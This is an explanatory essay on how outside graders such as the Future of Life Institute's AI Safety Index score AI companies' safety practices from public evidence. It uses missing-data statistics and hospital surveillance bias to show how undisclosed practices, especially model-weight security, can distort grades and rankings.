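# Bias from measuring only the observable in assessments of AI safety practice

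## How AI companies' safety practices are graded from public evidence

Several organisations publish letter grades, percentages or rankings meant to show how responsibly each AI company builds and releases its systems. As outsiders, the graders cannot read a company's internal records, so they rely mostly on what the company chooses to publish. They also use press reports, tests that they or others run on the company's models, and answers to questionnaires.

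Outsiders can grade only the safety work they can see. Some work leaves public evidence, such as a written policy or a reward scheme for people who find flaws, but other work leaves almost none. For example, a company may spend heavily on protecting its model weights (the files of learned numbers that make up an AI model) from theft without outsiders knowing. If the differences between companies in this unseen work don't match the differences in their visible work, grades will be biased toward whatever is easy to document. This is the bias from measuring only the observable, and its size depends a good deal on how graders turn evidence into a grade.

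### One assessment from start to finish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful example because the Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the evidence its graders saw. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The fourth, in July 2026, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The Institute chose them chiefly by capability, using the 11 April 2026 standings on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten on that date.

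An indicator is one practice or property on which graders judge every company in an assessment. The Index has 37 of them, 35 carried over from the previous edition, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment has 6 indicators, among them tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders before release.
- Current Harms has 9, including results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), watermarking and military use.
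- Safety Frameworks has 4, all about the documents in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks.
- Existential Safety has 4, on plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability has 4, three of them on whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing has 10, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models.

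Staff at the Institute then compiled a sheet of evidence for each indicator. Most of the evidence came from desk research: system cards (the technical reports that companies issue with a new model), papers, policy pages, interviews, testimony, benchmark results and investigative journalism. On 20 April 2026 the Institute also emailed companies a 35-question survey about matters they tend not to publish. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing policy. Five of the nine companies answered. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the sheets describe the flagship models of that spring. Sheets for the same company sometimes cover different models. For xAI, the risk-assessment sheets cover Grok 4.1, the watermarking sheet Grok 4.2 and the benchmark sheets Grok 4.3.

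The Institute's indicator on external testing before release, for example, covers who tested a model, what access they had and how independent they were. It divides independence into affiliation, choice of methods, access and freedom to publish. For Anthropic, the staff recorded that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and an unreleased version for behaviour relevant to misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The testers could publish after a review by the company. The entry is detailed, but it lists financial ties between tester and company as "not specified".

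The Institute sent the sheets on 3 June to seven reviewers, six of them academics in AI or its governance and one the head of an advocacy group. Not every reviewer grades every domain. For each domain they grade, reviewers read all the sheets and give each company a single letter grade, without grading individual indicators. The Institute sets no weights, so reviewers emphasise the indicators that seem most important to them. It describes what each letter means so that reviewers grade against a fixed standard rather than on a curve. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment.

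Each letter grade converts to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the mean of the reviewers' grades for that domain, and its overall score is the mean of its six domain scores. If three reviewers gave a company C, C+ and B- in one domain, its score there would be (2.0 + 2.3 + 2.7) / 3, or 2.33.

Some quirks follow from this. Domains count equally whatever their size, so an indicator in Governance & Accountability carries on average one twenty-fourth of the overall score, and an indicator in Information Sharing one sixtieth. The drop from D- to F costs 0.7 points, about twice as much as any other step. And the overall scores fit the letters in the Institute's table only if the Institute rounds down: Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+, although it lies much nearer to a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 earns a C, two hundredths short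 of a C+. (One line of the Institute's results text does give OpenAI a C+. The table has C, and so does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).)

The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much weight a given reviewer gave to evidence such as bug bounties. Without knowing those weights, they cannot recalculate a grade to include new evidence.

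### What the other assessments grade

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. It scores them on 65 criteria, each from 0%, when the framework does not mention the principle at all, to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch alone, scoring how well the leading companies are working to avert catastrophic risks. The latest update the Institute could list was from 15 September 2025. Stein-Perlman announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitting to not feeling great about the percentages and describing the site as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than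 any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, grades only how much developers make public about their models. The Future of Life Institute lists editions from October 2023 and May 2024, and the researchers published another in 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites an August 2025 study that was a one-time check of whether companies had kept their voluntary AI commitments to the White House. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a review of risk management at several companies, which UC Berkeley published in April 2026.

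The Index and SaferAI's ratings both had updates in the summer of 2026, while AI Lab Watch had gone most of a year without one. The projects also draw on one another's work. The Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI had gathered, but its own reviewers did the scoring. For its sheet on technical safety research, it started from AI Lab Watch's list of papers and added later work, along with research from companies that Stein-Perlman does not cover. When two scorecards agree about a company, part of the reason may be that their makers read the same documents.

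### Practice, disclosure and behaviour

A safety grade can reflect what a company does, what it discloses, or how its models behave. The Index contains indicators of all three kinds. They include whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release (practice) and whether it publishes its models' standing instructions (disclosure). Four benchmarks measure behaviour, including HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford that cover areas such as social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Researchers with access to a model can run tests like these without relying on the company's own claims.

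Safety benchmark scores and public evidence of safety practices can give very different impressions of a company. On HELM Safety, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6-max-preview scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with a result, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.97 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.96. Yet the Institute's staff looked for and found no public evidence that Alibaba tests for dangerous capabilities, uses external testers or runs bug bounties. Alibaba may do little of this work, or it may do a fair amount without publishing it. The benchmark can't settle which, because a model can reliably refuse harmful requests whether or not anyone tested its ability to help build a weapon.

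Practice is the hardest to grade because most of the evidence comes from what companies disclose. The Institute intends its Risk Assessment domain to cover assessments that companies have carried out, not ones they have promised. But the evidence on dangerous-capability tests comes from model cards, which companies write themselves. The Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor implementation and that it has to assume official reports are truthful, so its grades for practice largely reflect how companies describe their own practice.

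SaferAI's ratings are easier to interpret than the Index's overall score because they grade a document, the company's written safety framework. In one round, SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, partly because Google DeepMind had hedged more of its commitments. The Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall. Both results can be right, since the Index averages practice, disclosure and behaviour into one number, along with the reviewers' opinions of company policy. Those reviewers counted military contracts as a developing risk, which eWeek describes as a judgment on the companies' policy shifts, not evidence that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

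### Two kinds of gap

Any of these assessments fits in a table with a row for each company and a column for each indicator. The table below covers four companies from the Index. Its first two evidence columns show indicators the Institute included, and the last shows a practice the Institute says it cannot assess.

| Company | External testing before release | HELM Safety score (0 to 1) | Spending on protecting model weights |
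|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | 0.96 | *dropped* |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular and others | *blank* | *dropped* |
| DeepSeek | *blank* | 0.80 | *dropped* |
| Z.ai | None commissioned | 0.81 | *dropped* |

The last column is a dropped indicator, a practice that an assessment leaves out for all companies because comparable evidence is lacking. Evidence is comparable if it is of the same kind and quality for every company and good enough to judge the differences between them. Companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, so the Institute looks at a related subject, how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company could assess those risks well and still protect its own weights badly.

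A blank is an empty cell, where an included indicator has no evidence for one company. Meta's Muse Spark had no result on HELM Safety or any of the other three benchmarks. For DeepSeek, the Institute's staff found no public mention of external testing. Z.ai told the Institute in the survey that it had commissioned no external testing, so its entry in the same column is an answer, although it may look like a blank. If Z.ai had ignored the survey, as DeepSeek did, the two cells might well have looked identical.

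Some cases fall in between. The Index includes an indicator on whether independent experts review a company's own safety evaluations, and the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". This indicator has as little information as the one on weight protection, but the Institute kept it, so reviewers can mark every company down on it, which they can't do for a dropped indicator.

The two gaps also distort assessments differently. Readers of the evidence sheets can see a blank, and it directly affects one company, whose grade then depends on how the reviewers interpret the missing information. A dropped indicator leaves no blank, so a scorecard can look complete even when whole columns are missing. Because the remaining indicators take up all the weight, the grades don't reflect whether a company excelled at an omitted practice or neglected it.

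The visible part of an assessment is the relevant practices it has evidence on, and the hidden part is those it has no evidence on because indicators were dropped or left blank. Readers can't tell from the published grades how filling in the hidden part would change the grades or the ranking of the companies. If the companies with the best visible practices also have the best hidden ones, the ranking would hardly change. If some company does its most careful work out of public view, it would rise, and a company with good paperwork and weak security would fall.

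## How indicators without comparable evidence are left out

When the Future of Life Institute revised its Index in the summer of 2025, it gave five criteria for choosing indicators:

- High signal value: an indicator should bring out real differences in what companies invest in and prioritise.
- Implementation focus: measures that a company has demonstrably taken come before promises.
- Information availability: enough public evidence must exist to evaluate the practice.
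- Clear definition: graders must be able to apply the indicator consistently to every company.
- Leadership recognition: an indicator should reward exceptional practice while holding everyone to an adequate standard.

Most of these criteria concern how well an indicator measures safety practice. Information availability depends on what companies publish, and a practice can meet every other criterion and still fail this one. Spending on protecting model weights, which the Institute calls critical but admits it can't assess, is probably an example.

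The Institute also concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it concentrates on practices it can observe and document. A few indicators do partly cover culture. One covers whether employees seem able to raise concerns safely, based on leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. Another, on risk governance, includes whether a company's safety framework provides for a safety-minded culture. But outsiders seldom learn what happens when, for example, an engineer raises a doubt in the week before a launch.

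The Future of Life Institute repeated both admissions in its next two editions. In Summer 2026, it added that many real-world harms, such as self-harm linked to chatbots and effects on education, are hard to compare across companies, so it expects its Current Harms domain to understate the scope of harm.

### What changed between editions

The rule about evidence dates from the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, published in December 2024. The Institute selected 42 indicators for relevance and comparability. To meet the comparability criterion, it omitted any precaution for which it lacked conclusive evidence that companies differed.

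The 85-question survey for that edition suggests what the rule excluded. Its first page was about cybersecurity. The Institute asked how many security specialists a company employed and how often it paid outsiders to try to break into its systems. It also asked about background checks on staff with access to model weights, and whether changes to deployment systems needed more than one person's approval. None of the 42 indicators was devoted to any of these topics.

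Only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) filled in the survey. Zhipu reported 50 specialists working on cybersecurity for its frontier AI in February 2024, and xAI reported none. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to public documents instead, and OpenAI declined to share anything. Google DeepMind's links included a high-level description of its security controls. Meta's included a paper about the cybersecurity risks and capabilities of language models rather than Meta's own defenses.

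The Institute therefore had headcounts from two companies, general descriptions from some of the others and nothing from OpenAI. A difference of 50 to 0 is large, but nobody could say where the other four companies stood on the same measure. The reviewers received the survey answers and could use them as they saw fit, so one of them may have given Zhipu some credit, but readers of the scorecard couldn't tell whether this had happened.

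By Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute had cut the list to 33 indicators and the survey to 34 questions. The new survey had sections on whistleblowing, external testing, companies' internal use of their models, and safety practices and teams, but none on cybersecurity. Three of seven companies responded that summer and five of eight the following winter, possibly because a shorter survey was easier to answer. But without the cybersecurity questions, the Institute had no easy way to learn whether more companies would now answer those too.

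Lack of evidence can't explain every removal. The Institute removed its analysis of terms of service, although the 2024 edition had evidence for all six companies. That analysis revealed few differences between them, since all six offered their services "as is" and disclaimed warranties. The Institute also removed its indicators on carbon offsets, data crawling, boards of directors and pre-training risk assessments. For the risk assessments, it had found information on four companies but nothing on Meta or xAI.

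In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute removed two tests of robustness, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold up under attack. One was a challenge for AI agents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan, and the other was a Cisco evaluation using automated jailbreaks. Both were one-off exercises without protocols that others could repeat on newly released models.

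To replace them, the Institute adopted a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, which helped get results for the latest models. The set covers deception, harmful behaviour, overconfidence, resistance to jailbreaks and misuse for bioweapons. So the Institute could arrange more evidence on behaviour when the earlier evidence was no longer available. It can't do the same for a company's internal security, because outsiders can test a model they have access to but can't inspect the company that made it.

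The Institute also added three indicators of signed commitments or statements:

- whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- whether it takes part in the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul
- whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

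The Institute itself issued the superintelligence statement. Signatures are convenient evidence because they are public and take the same form for every company. But they record promises and opinions, which fits poorly with the criterion of putting demonstrated measures first. The Institute does describe the Seoul indicator as measuring adherence, which would take more evidence than a signature. A list of signatories does little to help the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty claims", which the Future of Life Institute says was one of the Index's original aims.

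These additions also affected how much indicators count toward the overall score. Information Sharing grew from six indicators to ten because the Institute added the three signature indicators and moved one on lobbying from Governance & Accountability. If reviewers weight the ten evenly, those three together make up a twentieth of that score, which does not include spending on protecting model weights.

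The Institute's reports give different counts of the Summer 2025 indicators. The Summer report states and lists 33, but the Winter report refers to keeping "32 out of 34". Only 33 fits the Winter total of 35, which is reached by removing the two robustness tests and adding four indicators (the new benchmark set and the three signature indicators).

For Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. Military use had been in the first edition but in neither of the 2025 editions. The Institute keeps the list largely stable so that readers can follow a company's progress, but this also means that gaps tend to persist.

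### Which practices have no indicator

Comparing the Index with a list compiled without requiring public evidence helps show what the Index leaves out. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) listed 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They drew on what companies were already doing or planning, proposals in the literature and discussions with experts. They then invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate their agreement that companies should follow each practice, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The 51 who replied gave the practices an average rating of 1.39.

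The Index covers the most highly rated practices fairly well. Risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) all scored 1.8 or 1.9, and the Risk Assessment domain covers each in some form. Coverage of lower-rated practices is much patchier. None of the 14 practices below has its own indicator in the Summer 2026 edition.

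| Practice in the 2023 survey | Mean agreement | Nearest match in the Index |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for responding to security incidents | 1.7 | Response to major safety incidents |
| Dangerous-capability tests after deployment | 1.7 | Dangerous-capability tests in general |
| A significant share of staff working on safety | 1.7 | Published safety research |
| Review of research for potential harm before publication | 1.7 | No close match |
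| Risk assessment before training | 1.6 | Removed after the 2024 edition |
| Emergency plan for restricting or switching off a model | 1.6 | Response to major safety incidents |
| Protection against espionage | 1.6 | Security plans in safety frameworks |
| Adoption of security standards | 1.5 | Security plans in safety frameworks |
| Sharing security information with other companies | 1.5 | Reporting incidents to governments and peers |
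| Dual control (two people for sensitive actions) | 1.4 | No close match |
| Security to match that of intelligence agencies | 1.4 | Security plans in safety frameworks |
| Checks on customers' identities | 1.4 | No close match |
| Background checks on directors and key staff | 1.3 | No close match |
| Tracking all copies of model weights | 1.3 | No close match |

Security is the largest gap. Schuett and colleagues classify six of these practices as information security, and experts rated these six about 1.5 on average, slightly above the average for the whole list. The experts evidently considered security at least as important as the practices that the Institute grades.

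Some of the other practices were already hard to see in 2023. Schuett and colleagues could find no public information on risk assessments before training or on emergency plans, and no public statements about how far companies were testing for dangerous capabilities after deployment.

When the Index has an indicator close to one the experts were asked about, it tends to measure something with a public record. For instance, the experts were asked about the share of staff working on safety, while the Institute tracks published safety research. A company with a large safety team that publishes little could look worse than one with a small team that publishes a lot.

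The experts backed a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team, but the Index has no separate indicator for any of them. Its risk-governance indicator does cover who is responsible for risk and who oversees it, and one of the Institute's 2026 recommendations to Google DeepMind was to establish an executive risk officer. Graders can therefore give credit for such arrangements if a company's safety framework mentions them.

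The 2023 list also has gaps, since respondents suggested another 50 practices, including whistleblower protection, which has three indicators in the Index. The statements were quite abstract, which Schuett and colleagues think raised agreement. Matching indicators to practices also takes some judgment, especially when a framework describes a security measure that nobody outside the company can check.

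Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of the hidden share, the fraction of the weight in a complete assessment that the hidden part would carry. If all 50 practices counted equally, the 14 in the table would carry 28% of the weight. Giving partial credit for the near matches would lower that figure, and adding safety culture to the list would raise it.

### How large the error is

Suppose that a company's score is a weighted average of its scores on individual practices. Let *h* be the hidden share, *V* the company's average score on the visible part and *H* its average on the hidden part. A complete assessment would then give:

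full score = (1 − *h*)*V* + *hH*

If graders drop the hidden part, they publish *V* instead. The error is the published score minus the full score:

*V* − [(1 − *h*)*V* + *hH*] = *hV* − *hH* = *h*(*V* − *H*)

The error in an assessment depends on how much of a company's practice is hidden and how much the hidden practices differ in quality from the visible ones. The company's score is too high if its visible practices are better than its hidden ones, and too low if they are worse. If both are equally good, the error is zero however much is hidden.

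Two imaginary companies are graded on the Index's scale, where a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0. Company A publishes thorough test reports and a detailed framework but has weak internal security. Company B publishes less but protects its models well. The hidden share is 0.4.

| | Visible average | Hidden average | Full score | Error if the hidden part is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
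| Company B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

Company A's full score is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 2.2, and Company B's is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 2.4. A leads by a full grade on visible practice alone, but B leads by 0.2 when hidden practice is included. The order reverses even though visible practice has more weight and the graders scored all of it correctly.

The ranking can change only if the errors differ between companies, because equal errors move every score by the same amount. Suppose every company in the Summer 2026 Index were half a point worse on hidden practices than on visible ones, again with a hidden share of 0.4. Every published score would then be 0.2 too high. Correcting for this would lower Anthropic's 2.66, OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 to 2.46, 2.08 and 1.81, with the same gaps between them.

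An error shared by all the companies still affects their grades. In this case, Google DeepMind's C would become a C-. This matters to readers who want to know whether any company is good enough, not just which one is ahead. Some of the Institute's main findings are about the level of the whole industry, such as that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety.

The ranking also stays the same if the companies are equally good at the hidden practices, although the errors in their scores then differ. If A and B both had a hidden average of 2.0, their full scores would be 2.6 and 2.0, so A would still lead, but by 0.6 instead of 1.0. Dropping the analysis of terms of service therefore probably did little harm to the ranking, because the companies' terms were so similar. Omitting security could have affected it more, judging by the 50 specialists at Zhipu and none at xAI.

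The formula fits the Index only approximately. Reviewers choose their own emphasis, so the Index has no single value of *h*, and some reviewers may draw on knowledge from elsewhere. The example also assumes that *h* is the same for both companies. This is true for dropped indicators but not always for blanks, because one company can have more blanks than another.

### The case for leaving them out

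The Future of Life Institute says it designed its indicators around the limits of what companies disclose and focused on areas where it could identify meaningful differences. The reasoning is that an indicator nobody can score doesn't help readers judge which company is better. If the Institute added a column for spending on protecting model weights, its reviewers wouldn't know the figure for any of the nine companies. They could guess, in which case companies' reputations would probably influence the grades, or they could give every company the same mark, which would add nothing to the comparison. The Institute describes the indicators as a subset of important practices and advises readers to treat the results as one input among many.

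This is a good reason not to publish a separate grade for weight protection, but it is less convincing as a defence of the overall score. Leaving out the hidden part gives the same result as assuming that each company is exactly as good at hidden practices as at visible ones, because the full score equals *V* when *H* equals *V*. Graders who drop an indicator to avoid guessing are therefore still making an assumption, which favours any company whose paperwork is better than its security.

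An empty column can still be useful, because it shows readers that no company has disclosed anything. The Institute kept such a column for independent review of safety evaluations, and the August 2025 study of the White House commitments kept an indicator on the security of model weights. Keeping the column also gives companies a reason to publish, since a company that discloses good work on a practice with no indicator can expect little or no improvement in its grade.

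## Why evidence is missing, and why it is not missing by chance

Leaving a company's hidden practices out of its grade can raise or lower the grade, depending on how good those practices are. Graders can't observe their quality, but they often have some idea why a company has published nothing, and that reason is evidence of it. A company that never ran a safety test and a company that keeps its security arrangements secret can leave identical blanks in an assessment. Ignoring both blanks would probably overrate the first company and underrate the second.

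### Three kinds of missing data

Building on a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by what the chance of a value being missing depends on. Let *Y* be the quality of a company's practice on one indicator, and let *X* be everything else on record about the company, such as its country, size and results on other indicators. Let *R* be 1 if graders have evidence on the indicator and 0 if they have a blank.

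- Data are missing completely at random if P(*R* = 0 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 0), so that every company has the same chance of a blank. This might happen if a spam filter swallowed a few of the graders' survey emails.
- Data are missing at random if P(*R* = 0 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 0 | *X*). Once the observed data are taken into account, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. Suppose Chinese companies publish fewer test reports than American ones, but careful and careless companies in the same country publish equally often. A blank then reveals nothing about a company's testing to a grader who already knows where the company is based.
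- Data are missing not at random if P(*R* = 0 | *X*, *Y*) still depends on *Y* after accounting for *X*. This would be the case if companies tested whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon and published only the reassuring results.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the missing values can follow a strong pattern, as long as recorded facts explain it. Graders can use similar companies that did publish to estimate a value that is missing at random, but the same estimate will be biased if the value is missing not at random.

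Nobody can tell from the observed data alone which of the two applies. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) calls the missing-at-random assumption untestable. For example, suppose 100 companies look alike in everything on record. Forty publish evidence about their external testing, which is strong at 30 and weak at 10. The other 60 publish nothing. The table gives two possible explanations.

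| | Silent companies | Strong companies that publish | Weak companies that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 45 strong, 15 weak | 30 of 75 (40%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Missing not at random | 15 strong, 45 weak | 30 of 45 (67%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |

Outsiders would see the same 40 documents and the same 60 blanks either way, although 75 companies are strong under one explanation and only 45 under the other. If *s* is the fraction of silent companies that are strong, the overall fraction is:

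0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × *s*

The published record gives every number except *s*. Studying the 40 documents more closely doesn't help find it, because the explanations differ only about the other 60 companies. Graders have even less to work with for a dropped indicator, since they may have no documents at all.

Outside knowledge can sometimes rule out some explanations for why data are missing. Jiang and Ding studied a survey of HIV in rural Malawi, where many people's test results were missing. Because HIV infection is permanent, someone who tests negative in a later round must have been negative in an earlier round that they missed. Enough such results could contradict the assumption that people missed the earlier round for reasons unrelated to HIV.

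Safety practices can change, so a company's practice this year doesn't settle what it did last year. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A shadow variable could also help statisticians deal with missing data. This is a variable that is related to the missing value but has no separate effect on whether that value is missing. Finding one for company safety would require its own assumptions.

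### What "random" can mean for nine companies

People at a company decide whether to publish its test results, usually for reasons they could explain. Unpublished results therefore differ from missing responses in a household survey, where chance partly determines who is at home when the interviewer calls.

The probabilities can still describe what graders know. A value is then missing at random if, given everything else graders know about a company, learning the true quality of its practice would not change how likely they thought a blank was. This assumption is coherent but hard to believe for most safety indicators, because the people who decide whether to publish a report have usually read it.

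Nine companies are also too few to compare each one with similar companies. Mistral is the only European company in the 2026 Index. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the 35-question survey. Using its answers to fill in those of Alibaba and DeepSeek would require assuming that a company's willingness to answer is unrelated to what its answers would be.

Blanks also come in clusters. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI left 140 survey questions unanswered between them, but this may reflect only four decisions, one by each company. A statistical model that treated the 140 blanks as independent would greatly overestimate how much information they provide.

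xAI's case is suggestive, because 2026 was the first time it had failed to return the Institute's survey. Its overall grade fell from D to F in the same edition. Perhaps its practices got worse and it had less to say for itself. Perhaps the missing answers themselves lowered its grade, particularly as taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Or a busy employee may just have missed the deadline. Each explanation would fit the published record.

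### Reasons for silence

The simplest reason a company doesn't report on a practice is that it doesn't follow it. For example, no company in the 2026 Index had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model being assessed. These trials measure how much access to an AI model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. A company's hidden score on a practice it doesn't follow is at or near the bottom of the scale, so leaving the practice out makes the company's grade too high.

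When companies withhold poor results, their grades also tend to be too high, although the direction of the error depends on the indicator. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, finds that it does and leaves the result out of its system card. Graders who ignore the omission will overrate the model's safety. But if the indicator is whether the company tests at all, they will miss a practice that deserves some credit. Companies sometimes withhold unflattering documents too. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after the press had revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses (terms that forbid staff to criticise the company).

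Companies can best justify saying little when the subject is security, since describing their defences could help someone get past them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point only if they found enough documentation published by the company itself. Companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights. That commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Together, the companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points on these indicators. All 8 went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other eleven companies scored 0%.

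It seems unlikely that 11 large technology companies do nothing to control access to their valuable files, so scores based on public documents probably underrate many of them on security. The scores may underrate some more than others. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories largely do not develop models, so some may have had little to protect. They also think companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming their security, finances or reputation. A company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme works, so secrecy better explains why a company leaves out details than why it publishes nothing on the subject.

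Trade secrets have a similar effect. To test a model properly, a company has to draw out the most capable behaviour it can, and a good method for doing this may also help rivals improve their products. A company loses more by publishing a better method, so grades would be too low for the most inventive companies. Companies may also lack the authority to disclose material they have shared with governments or with one another, as Wang and colleagues note.

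Lawyers may also advise silence. OpenAI and Google are among the companies facing lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm before users' suicides, and anything a company publishes about known risks could become evidence. A company with serious problems has more reason to stay silent than one without them, so this silence will often make grades too high. But a careful company that investigates its near misses creates records that a careless one wouldn't have, and if its lawyers keep those records private, graders will miss some of its best work.

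Graders leave other blanks because they fail to find evidence that is already public. Wang and colleagues searched by hand and ran an AI search for each of their 480 company-indicator pairs. They still warn that their sources aren't exhaustive, partly because companies take documents down, bury them in their websites or fail to summarise what they have done. These blanks make grades too low and favour companies with well-organised websites. An English-speaking team is also more likely to miss a document in Chinese.

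Jiang and Ding show that recording why data are missing can help analysts narrow their estimates. The Malawi survey noted whether people had refused a test, were in hospital, were temporarily away or had moved. Refusal and hospitalisation were probably related to HIV, but moving probably wasn't. By treating only some of the reasons as unrelated to infection, Jiang and Ding more than halved the range of possible infection rates. They could also reclassify doubtful reasons to see how much the result changed.

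Safety graders could similarly record whether a company said it doesn't do something, declined to answer on security grounds or never replied. The Institute's survey already provides some of this information, such as Z.ai's statement that it had commissioned no external testing. But a company can choose the reason it gives. One with embarrassing results could cite security, and graders would have trouble disproving it.

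### Different norms in China

Every company's country is known, but adjusting for it may be hard. The Future of Life Institute admitted in 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. The Index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which the Institute considers much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies also had less reason to regulate themselves because China already had rules for generative AI.

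To remedy this, the Institute briefs its reviewers on Chinese rules. The 2026 briefing starts with binding national laws and regulations, which require companies to file details of their algorithms, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Some technical standards are formally voluntary but hard to ignore, because regulators use them to judge whether companies have complied with the law. Companies may even follow draft rules to stay on good terms with the government.

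The briefing suggests these differences may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments. It leaves reviewers to decide whether a company is more likely to keep its own promise, the usual evidence in the US, or to follow a draft law, which is more common evidence in China. For 2026, the Institute also gave reviewers summaries of relevant state laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the legal context no longer covers only China and the EU.

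The briefing should keep reviewers from treating every missing pledge as a sign of indifference, but it doesn't show how well a company complies. A company's assessment for a regulator could be excellent or perfunctory, and outsiders may never read it. The briefing is also of little help on catastrophic risk, because China has no binding national rules that explicitly address frontier AI risks. All three Chinese companies received an F in Risk Assessment.

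Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, Z.ai's overall score rose from 0.62 to 0.88 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 0.47. The briefing may have helped raise the scores, but the indicators, the evidence and some of the reviewers changed too. The Institute says Z.ai's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", which suggests that reviewers gave the company some credit for the rules it operates under.

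Even a perfect adjustment for country would remove only the differences between countries. Among Chinese companies, those with better practices may still be more willing to publish, in which case the data remain missing not at random.

### Companies that look harder find more

The companies discussed so far know something and keep quiet. A company may also have no bad news to publish because it hasn't looked for any. This is detection bias, which doctors also call surveillance bias, and it can make the more careful organisation look worse.

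Hospitals provide a well-measured example. Surgery can cause blood clots in the veins, and US hospitals' clot rates were widely reported as a measure of quality. Doctors find many clots by scanning for them. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined Medicare records for 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into quarters by how often they scanned. Per 1,000 patients, the quarter that scanned least averaged 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most averaged 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

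This could mean that hospitals with sicker patients scan more, although Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk. Their other results make that explanation less convincing. They scored hospitals' quality on features such as size and accreditations. The top quarter gave patients the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate might therefore have avoided some of the better ones.

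The arithmetic is the same for AI incidents:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × fraction detected

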